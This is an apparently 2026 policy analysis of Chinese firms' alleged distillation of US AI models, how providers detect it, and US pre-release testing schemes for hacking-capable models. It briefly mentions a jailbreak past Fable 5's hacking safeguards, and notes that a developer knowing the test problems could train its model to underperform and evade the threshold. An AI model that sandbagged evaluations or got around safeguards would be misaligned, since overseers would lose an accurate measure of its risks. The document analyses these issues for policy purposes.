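Anthropic alleged in February that distillers had conducted about 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, they would have collected 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of plain text. By comparison, Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes and its training text at trillions of words. The collected answers could not replace the bulk of a model's training, but they could matter a good deal in the later stages, where developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach skills like programming.

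Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can modify the model freely. A distiller gets an imperfect copy of only the abilities he asks for, but he can copy from each better model the developer releases, while the thief has to break in again. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

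The student model may also learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. A distiller who collects answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals to write malicious software. The Frontier Model Forum warns that adversarial distillation can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures, and Just Security cites academic and industry research suggesting the same. The distiller may then publish the student's weights for anyone to use.

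### The accusations of February to June 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attempts in February. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek staff in a letter to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Lawfare reports that Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, mostly about programming and coordinating several AI agents. Anthropic said it had found MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training the model the answers were meant for.

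The White House repeated the complaint in an April memorandum, NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) summarised it as an accusation against "China-backed actors", but the memorandum's phrase was "foreign entities, principally based in China", which identifies where the entities were mainly based but not who backed them.

Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior senators on the Banking Committee. The company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext (2026). The operators wanted Claude's abilities in software engineering and in the reasoning that agents need for long tasks,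 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic had an interest in how the senators responded to this because it was asking for government protection from its competitors. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's interest is a reason to have outsiders check the figures against its logs, which are the only records that can confirm them, but it doesn't suggest that the figures were invented.

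### Why limits on single accounts catch so little

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could have that many in a few weeks.

The Alibaba figures allow a better estimate because Anthropic gave dates. The campaign lasted 45 days, so 28.8 million exchanges make 640,000 a day, or about 26 per account if spread evenly over 25,000 accounts. At that rate, a cap of 100 a day would not have stopped any of the accounts. A cap of 20 would have, but it would also have stopped many paying customers, and the operators could have avoided it by using a third more accounts.

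Real campaigns spread their requests less evenly than this. Moonshot allegedly used only hundreds of accounts, some of which must have been much busier than average. Still, the averages show why a developer has to compare accounts. Twenty-six requests a day to fix programs look normal from one customer, but not if a thousand accounts with similar payment details send the same type of request, work through the night and all switch to a new model on the day of its release.

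Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. The accused firms also allegedly bought access through resellers that hide where requests come from, and spread their requests over several cloud services. One developer may then see only a fragment of a campaign, so the agencies want companies to compare what they find.

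### What the September advisory alleges

On 8 September the three agencies published advisory AA26-251A, the most detailed official account so far. NSA, CISA and FBI name six firms and list the American models that each one distilled:

| Firm | Period | American models named | What the firm allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3: reasoning, writing, legal work, agents |
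| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
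| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and its Codex version, GPT-5 Pro and Mini | Step 4: programming, agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The Alibaba entry covers an earlier period than Anthropic's letter, so it does not confirm the April to June campaign. In the MiniMax entry, the agencies say the firm also used Claude Code for its everyday software work, which is not distillation.

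Some of the details are inconsistent. The list for DeepSeek includes Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1, which it released in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month later and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates, as DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 through 2025, but if so, the campaign cannot have ended in mid-2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though they are the same Google model.

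This suggests that someone compiled the lists from several sources without checking them closely, and I would not base an argument on any single entry. The central accusation may still be true. The agencies may have drawn on evidence they cannot publish, and three American companies had independently reported similar conduct.

The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state, alleging only that it was likely aware. SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence of state direction and present the awareness as an inference. Some news reports were less cautious. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes the stronger claim that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice, though they did not direct it. In April, Toner was still asking the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether the firms were coordinating and whether the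 government was helping. The public text of September answers neither question.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six firms' development. Scale is good evidence that the firms wanted the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved their models.

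Nobody has published a convincing estimate of that improvement. Toner judged in April that distillation gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. She put at least as much weight on other factors, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. According to Just Security, the gain is hard to measure from outside because it depends on the skill in question, the design of the student model and how well the laboratory uses the data. The later accusations raised the number of known exchanges but did not make the gain easier to measure.

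Measuring directly how much distillation helped would require training two copies of the same student model, one with the American models' answers and one without. Only the accused firms could run that experiment. The gap between American and Chinese models is also weak evidence. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. Such a short lag could result from heavy distillation or from capable engineers reading the same published research as everyone else.

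DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train V3, a figure the agencies call misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. Those exclusions would make the figure a poor guide to the cost of building a frontier model even if DeepSeek had never prompted Claude.

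The answers are cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its mid-range models in 2025, and at that price 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000. The agencies' "true cost" must be what the American companies spent to create a model that could give such answers. The distiller avoids part of that spending, but how much depends on how much the answers improve its model, which nobody outside can measure.

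US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more optimistic on the day of the advisory. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). "Never" is too strong, because the six firms also do their own research and allegedly learned from several teacher models at once. A student model trained only on one teacher's answers will struggle to surpass it.

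### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

Fortune (2026) presented the February dispute as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. In American law, breach of contract falls between the two, and the accusers' case is strongest there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the distillers had broken their terms of service by training competing models. Anthropic also bars customers in China. If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts, the firms broke that rule too and lied to do so.

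A contract gives a company limited remedies. The company can close the accounts and sue for damages, but to recover any money it has to show who was behind accounts opened under false names and then collect from a firm overseas.

Trade-secret law is less certain. A developer would first have to show that the distiller took a secret, and it is odd to call an answer secret when any paying customer can get it. Toner suggests that a court might treat distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a firm recreate a competitor's training data. Hidden reasoning seems to me a better candidate for a trade secret than ordinary answers, because the developer deliberately kept it from customers.

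The developer would also have to prove that the distiller used improper means. Using a false account looks much like misrepresentation. But reverse engineering is lawful, and distillers could argue that they did the same thing as an engineer who buys a competitor's machine and studies how it behaves. The developer could reply that this defense only protects someone who bought the machine honestly. The outcome may depend on how much the false names affected what the distiller could learn.

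Copyright is of little help because American law protects works with human authors, and a model's answers mostly have none. Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because showing that officials knew about a commercial project doesn't prove that the distillers meant to benefit a government or knew they would. In Linwei Ding's case, even an application to a government talent programme was not enough to prove economic espionage.

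Other recent cases involve ordinary theft. Toner cites an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. She also cites a spring 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Those attackers broke into systems they had no right to enter, while a distiller uses a service that is open to the public, though they may have no right to be a customer.

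China rejects the whole complaint. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes an earlier embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed that development to self-reliance.

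China's commerce ministry gave the fullest answer on 9 September, and National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates it in full. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It said American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively. It objected to security agencies siding with private companies, and to user agreements with broad geographical restrictions, which it considers unfair. It offered talks, but threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

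The charge of double standards is only partly fair. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and allow others to build on them, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, so an American company may distil it. A Chinese company that distils Claude through false accounts has no such permission, and the ministry does not mention those accounts in its statement.

The argument is stronger against the moral tone of the American complaint. CyberScoop points out that the companies calling for protection face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations, who say the companies trained models on their work without permission. Developers reply that learning from a text differs from copying it, but a distiller could say much the same about learning from a model's answers. The ministry also has a point about geography, because a Chinese firm cannot become an honest customer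 of Anthropic if Anthropic won't sell to it. This doesn't excuse fraud, but it means the dispute is partly about who may buy access.

None of the six accused firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies did provide names, dates and methods, but outsiders can't check these without the developers' logs. Unless a firm explains where its training data came from, or a developer releases records that others can examine, the public has to weigh detailed accusations against a general denial. I find it credible that Chinese firms trained on American models' answers in breach of the developers' terms, which is the main accusation,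 but the public evidence doesn't support calling this theft.

### Should developers secretly give worse answers?

The agencies' most contentious advice is that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, a developer might shorten the model's reasoning, have it reach a correct answer by a different path or vary its style, all of which make the answers less useful as training data. The developer might also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies also recommend that developers tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

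Developers have a good reason for the secrecy. A distiller who learns that a developer has caught one account will switch to another, but a distiller who doesn't notice may spend weeks training on poor data.

Legitimate customers can look like distillers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that businesses with high volumes of requests show some of the same signs. A software company that has a model check its programs every night sends it large numbers of very similar prompts at odd hours.

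Even a good detector would wrongly flag many customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose 25,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other accounts. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 99,750 innocent ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other accounts, about 31 per cent of those flagged would still be innocent. These figures are invented, but any developer with many honest customers has the same problem.

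The harm from a mistake depends on the alteration. A customer loses little if the model reaches the right answer by an unusual route. If the developer quietly switches the nightly check to a weaker model, the software company may ship a flaw that the better model would have found. The company paid for the better model and has no way of knowing it should complain. The Next Web observes that the agencies are advising private companies to do this to users against whom they have proven nothing.

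Secrecy may even be least effective against the people it is meant for. The same advisory describes Chinese firms with sophisticated systems for judging the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. A firm that tests every batch before training on it has a fair chance of noticing a decline, while a small business without such tests will go on trusting the answers.

The exception for researchers doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a developer can inform only the researchers it knows about. An independent researcher who sends thousands of similar test prompts from an ordinary account could easily trigger the detector and then publish results about a model that other customers don't get.

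Developers have gentler options for dealing with suspicious accounts. The agencies themselves recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of subscriptions used at the scale of a large business. An honest company can prove its identity with some annoyance, but the operator of 25,000 false accounts would have to do so for each one. It seems better to start with these measures and reserve silent changes for accounts where the developer has strong evidence. Toner warned in April that many measures against distillation would also catch legitimate customers, and that a narrow focus on distillation could draw staff away from detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks.

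## How do companies give the government early access to their models?

Since 2024, American AI companies have let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, under agreements that each company signs separately. In 2026, the Trump administration added a classified scheme for models with strong hacking ability. Officials use both mainly to find out what hostile actors could do with a model, while developers remain mostly responsible for keeping it from them.

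### The CAISI agreements

According to MeriTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated both agreements to suit its own priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links the timing to officials' alarm at the hacking ability of Anthropic's new Mythos model. Microsoft also signed a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

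The centre has since changed its name again, to match the president's preferred term for AI. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Evaluators examine models before release and sometimes after. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

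Developers often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The customer version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it would reveal much more about how well the model refuses than about what it can do. Testers need to know what it can do because some users will find ways around the safeguards, and a spy who stole the weights could train the refusals away. But during the test, government staff can use a more dangerous version than any customer can.

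By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but the public has seen the results of only a few. NIST lists a joint pre-release test with the British institute and an evaluation of several models from China's DeepSeek. In 2026 CAISI added evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The DeepSeek work found significant security flaws in the company's downloadable models, according to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports on Chinese models help businesses decide whether to use them, but they don't cover the American models that CAISI tests under the agreements.

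Budd, a Republican, wrote because officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo, The Wall Street Journal had described the instruction as a pause while agencies carried out the president's June executive order. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* overstated this slightly in November when it said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, so the centre finished its assessment of that model after the executive order, and NIST has since put out new draft guidance, including one document open for comment until February 2027. The missing reports seem to be those on how safely particular American models perform.

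The centre is also small for its task. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

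### Following a model through Executive Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate route for early access, run by the security agencies and limited to hacking. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests and design a voluntary framework with developers. CAISI's parent body has only a consulting role.

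Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its first outside partners on 1 March 2027. It starts by asking the government whether the model, which is still in development, is a covered frontier model. Asking is voluntary, but it is the only way for the developer to find out, because the threshold is classified.

Agencies then test the model. They might give it programs with hidden flaws and count how many flaws it finds and how many it can turn into working attacks. The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order sets no deadline for the decision and provides no appeal. It also doesn't cover cases where the developer keeps training the model after the tests and the model gets better at hacking.

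If the director decides that the model is above the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". In this case, access could start on 30 January. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) describes the 30 days as a review before public release, but in the order's text they come before the release to partners. Public release may follow weeks or months later, and the order sets no minimum or maximum for that gap.

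The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, so the partners might include a large bank and an electricity company. Under another section, CISA is to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to such models where appropriate.

The developer can release the model on 1 March even if the testers are unhappy or haven't finished, because the order bars compulsory licensing. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that agencies and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and that even an agreed fix takes time. The order has no procedure for settling such disagreements.

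The order's bar on licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Those powers include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

An earlier draft from May would have given the government 90 days. Under that draft, the imagined developer would have had to hand over its model by 1 December 2026 to keep its March date. Trump held the draft back, saying he worried it would stifle innovation. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade him to do so, but dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days.

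Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). He also said the government would review only models that were a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not minor new versions. The order contains no such limit and lets the NSA set the threshold.

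In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists worries that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because rejected companies currently cannot tell why they were turned down. The extra check would use up some of a short review period, but the federation considers this manageable.

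### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July 2026. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse exists because models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them.

Suppose five companies ask their models to search the same widely used networking software. All five find the same serious flaw, along with hundreds of minor or imaginary ones, and send everything to the three volunteers who maintain the software. The volunteers could spend weeks on duplicates while the serious flaw stays unpatched. A clearinghouse can divide the search among the companies in advance, check which flaws are real, tell the maintainers which to repair first, and help get the patch to the hospitals and banks that need it.

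This could also help protect AI companies from spies. They run the same networking software as everyone else, so each flaw the clearinghouse gets fixed leaves spies one fewer way into their systems.

However, a central list of serious unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The clearinghouse would have to protect the list at least as well as a developer protects its weights, and patch flaws quickly enough to keep the list short. The NSA also has mixed interests, because it gathers foreign intelligence and could use some of the flaws itself. The order doesn't address whether the NSA may leave a flaw unpatched for that purpose. Companies may be less willing to report flaws if they suspect it will.

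### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline, but it did not disclose what was in it, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported the same day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

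Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) without government interference, and the White House agreed.

The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap if the aim is to prepare for foreign hackers, who can use an open model without opening an account or stealing anything. Early access would arguably be most useful for these models, because a developer can restrict a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

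Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to officials on 3 August. They asked how agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would be involved and how a developer could appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers toward Chinese ones. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not done so the next day.

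Officials said little in reply. Campus Technology reports that one told Axios that "discussions with industry about next steps are underway". The best argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed hacking tests would show attackers how to measure and improve their own tools. A developer that knew the test problems could also train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold.

Those arguments justify keeping the test problems secret, but not the rules on who decides, how long a decision takes, who can become a trusted partner and how agencies must guard the models they receive. The senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which is a sensible way to separate the two. Until the White House publishes something similar, outsiders can't tell how many models have gone through the framework or whether the tests affected their release.

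### Project Glasswing and the June shutdown

Anthropic was giving defenders early access before the order existed. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it held Mythos back from general release and gave it to selected companies and organisations, which used it to look for flaws in important software.

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. For example, a partner that makes software for managing hospital records might ask the model to examine its code, and the model might find a flaw that would let a stranger read patients' files. The partner's engineers would confirm the flaw, write a patch and send it to the hospitals. If the hospitals install it before attackers have a model as good as Mythos, the attackers can't use that flaw against them.

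The benefit depends heavily on the last step, because attackers can compare the patched program with the old one and work out what the engineers fixed. A hospital that is slow to update is then in more danger than before. The head start also doesn't protect software whose makers have neither access to the model nor a partner checking the software for them.

On 9 June Anthropic launched two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with extra safeguards around hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Global Government Forum, he expressed concern in his letter that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks. The published accounts of the letter mention no case of this happening.

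The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone, so American hospitals and banks also lost access.

The government acted after a company it called a trusted partner told it about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Neither side published enough for outsiders to decide who was right.

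Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company described as a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after adding safeguards that block more hacking requests. In the few days before the controls were lifted, the government had imposed by order something very close to the partner stage that its voluntary framework was supposed to create.

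### Does early access protect models from spies?

The order's framework covers what a model can do, but the public text does not mention checking how well the developer protects the weights. A company that kept them on a poorly protected server could complete every step described above without a security check, unless the secret framework adds one. The CAISI agreements also focus on the model, though knowing which models are most dangerous at least lets officials judge which are most worth protecting.

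Meanwhile every organisation that receives early access is another one for spies to attack. The order recognises this where the government is concerned. It makes official access subject to "appropriate" requirements of six kinds:

- confidentiality, so that officials don't pass on what they learn about the model;
- cybersecurity, for the systems on which they use or store it;
- insider risk, which would normally mean screening and monitoring the staff involved;
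- protection of intellectual property;
- limits on use, which could stop an agency from borrowing a test model for its own operations;
- nondisclosure.

The explanations here use the ordinary meanings of the terms, because the order doesn't define them and leaves the details to the unpublished framework. The clause on trusted partners has no such list, although a partner such as a regional electricity company will usually have weaker security than the NSA.

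How much a spy could gain depends on the form of access. If partners connect to a model running on the developer's servers, the weights stay there. A spy who takes over a partner's account can use the model for hacking, or collect its answers for distillation, until someone notices. If an agency gets a copy of the weights to run on a classified network, there is a second copy to steal. The order uses only the word "access", which could mean either.

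The risk of a breach grows with the number of partners, so a developer would want strict limits on what each account can do. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its account to a spy during the early-access period, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. In practice, a state would attack the weakest partner first. Adding another partner may help defenders enough to be worth the risk, but only if that partner has important software to check.

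Models shared with the government may still be exposed to foreign hackers, who have also taken data from American agencies, as in the breaches of FBI and CIA systems reported in December 2026. The government may also lack staff for the work. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the framework, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, which may make it harder for the agency to test the models and guard them.

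Early access still makes sense as a defence against hacking, because an attacker with a powerful model is much less dangerous if the flaws it would find have already been fixed. This holds whether the attacker stole the model, opened a false account or downloaded a similar one. But early access does little to prevent the theft of weights or training methods, and careless sharing could make misuse and distillation easier.

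### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September sets out four controls: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. In the passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

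These controls are meant to catch a model that misbehaves. A thief who copies a well-behaved model would not trigger any of them, and an auditor could approve all four at a company with poor defences against spies. The outside audits could become more useful against espionage if the companies chose to have auditors also check how well model weights are secured.

The accord includes no stated consequences for a company that breaks it, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". But the four controls don't give any company the right to inspect another. The signatories agreed only to meet and develop shared standards.

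Sacks argued that the accord still had legal force because securities law and other existing laws would punish a company that ignored what its auditors found. AI safety advocates told Reuters that those laws apply only after harm has happened. Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, liked the idea of independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the heads of the companies they audit. Samuel Hammond of the conservative Foundation for American Innovation saw the accord as a sign that the administration now took safety and security concerns seriously.

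The administration and the six companies met again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review their compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask in January which auditor each company hired. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge unless the companies publish them. State laws, including one that California passed in September, are beginning to set rules for such audits.

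### Can a company refuse?

A company can legally stay out of the CAISI agreements, the framework or the accord, but it may hesitate to do so because the government is also a customer and a regulator. Campus Technology lists federal contracts, research funding, classified work and export controls among the ways officials could pressure a company that declined.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the terms, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge concluded the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. About two months after the designation, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, to use their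 technology on classified networks.

The dispute was over military use, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company for refusing a security test, but other developers would still have noticed it. Some people wondered whether it also motivated the June export order. Allies of the administration denied this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

The same month, according to Gold, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Such a request has no legal force, but this one came while the government was keeping a competitor's best models off the market.

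Companies can also push back. Industry objections helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and three developers won their point on A/B testing before most people knew a draft existed. The Brennan Center notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected to him while lobbying for exemptions. Small developers have far less of this influence and fewer staff to handle a classified review.

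The June shutdown gives companies reasons both to grant early access and to withhold it. A developer that shows officials a model early may learn of their concerns in time to address them, instead of receiving an export order three days after launch. But the order against Anthropic began with a report from another company, so any outsider who tests a model might find the jailbreak that gets it shut down. A framework with published rules on how the government may use test results would reduce that fear.

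Anthropic responded to the order by asking for legislation. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, Anthropic could lose the right to refuse, but it would know on what grounds officials could stop a release, and it could challenge them in court.

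## How do companies and governments share information about attacks?

Officials can learn what a model can do by testing it before its release, but to learn who is trying to copy or steal it, they depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. A 2015 statute encourages companies to share threat data by protecting those that do, but their lawyers worry that talking with competitors could create antitrust problems.

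### One warning from start to finish

Suppose a developer's security team notices 2,000 accounts that share a few payment cards, are active through the night and request the same kinds of programming help. The team suspects distillation, but a large software company's accounts might look similar, so the team has to examine what the customers did to find out. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects such monitoring when its purpose is defensive, though it might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance.

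Before the team shares anything outside the company, it removes some customer data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires a company to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The team would remove a patient's name from a prompt but could keep a card number used for 400 of the accounts, because the card number is connected to the threat. Software has to do most of this sorting because there are 2,000 accounts and perhaps a million prompts, and it will make mistakes.

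The team can send hashes instead of the prompts themselves. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a text, and the same text always produces the same hash. Nobody can feasibly turn the hash of a long text back into the original. A competitor can hash the prompts in its own logs and look for matches without reading anyone else's. But changing one comma in a prompt changes its hash completely, so operators who use software to reword each prompt will produce no matches. Competitors would catch more of these operators with a description of the accounts' behaviour, though they would also flag more innocent customers.

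The team then wants to warn competitors, because the same operators probably have accounts with them, but its lawyers worry about antitrust law. A list of suspicious payment cards and network addresses looks harmless, but a competitor might learn from a list of accounts and their monthly spending who the developer's customers are and what they pay. If the companies also agree not to serve a particular reseller, a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott.

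A developer that reports an attack to the government has to choose which agency to tell. The 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits generally covers threat data that companies send through the Department of Homeland Security's channels. A developer that instead calls a contact at the FBI or NSA may get less protection, even though that contact may be better able to help. Developers may also hesitate to give evidence of a security failure to a government that ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June.

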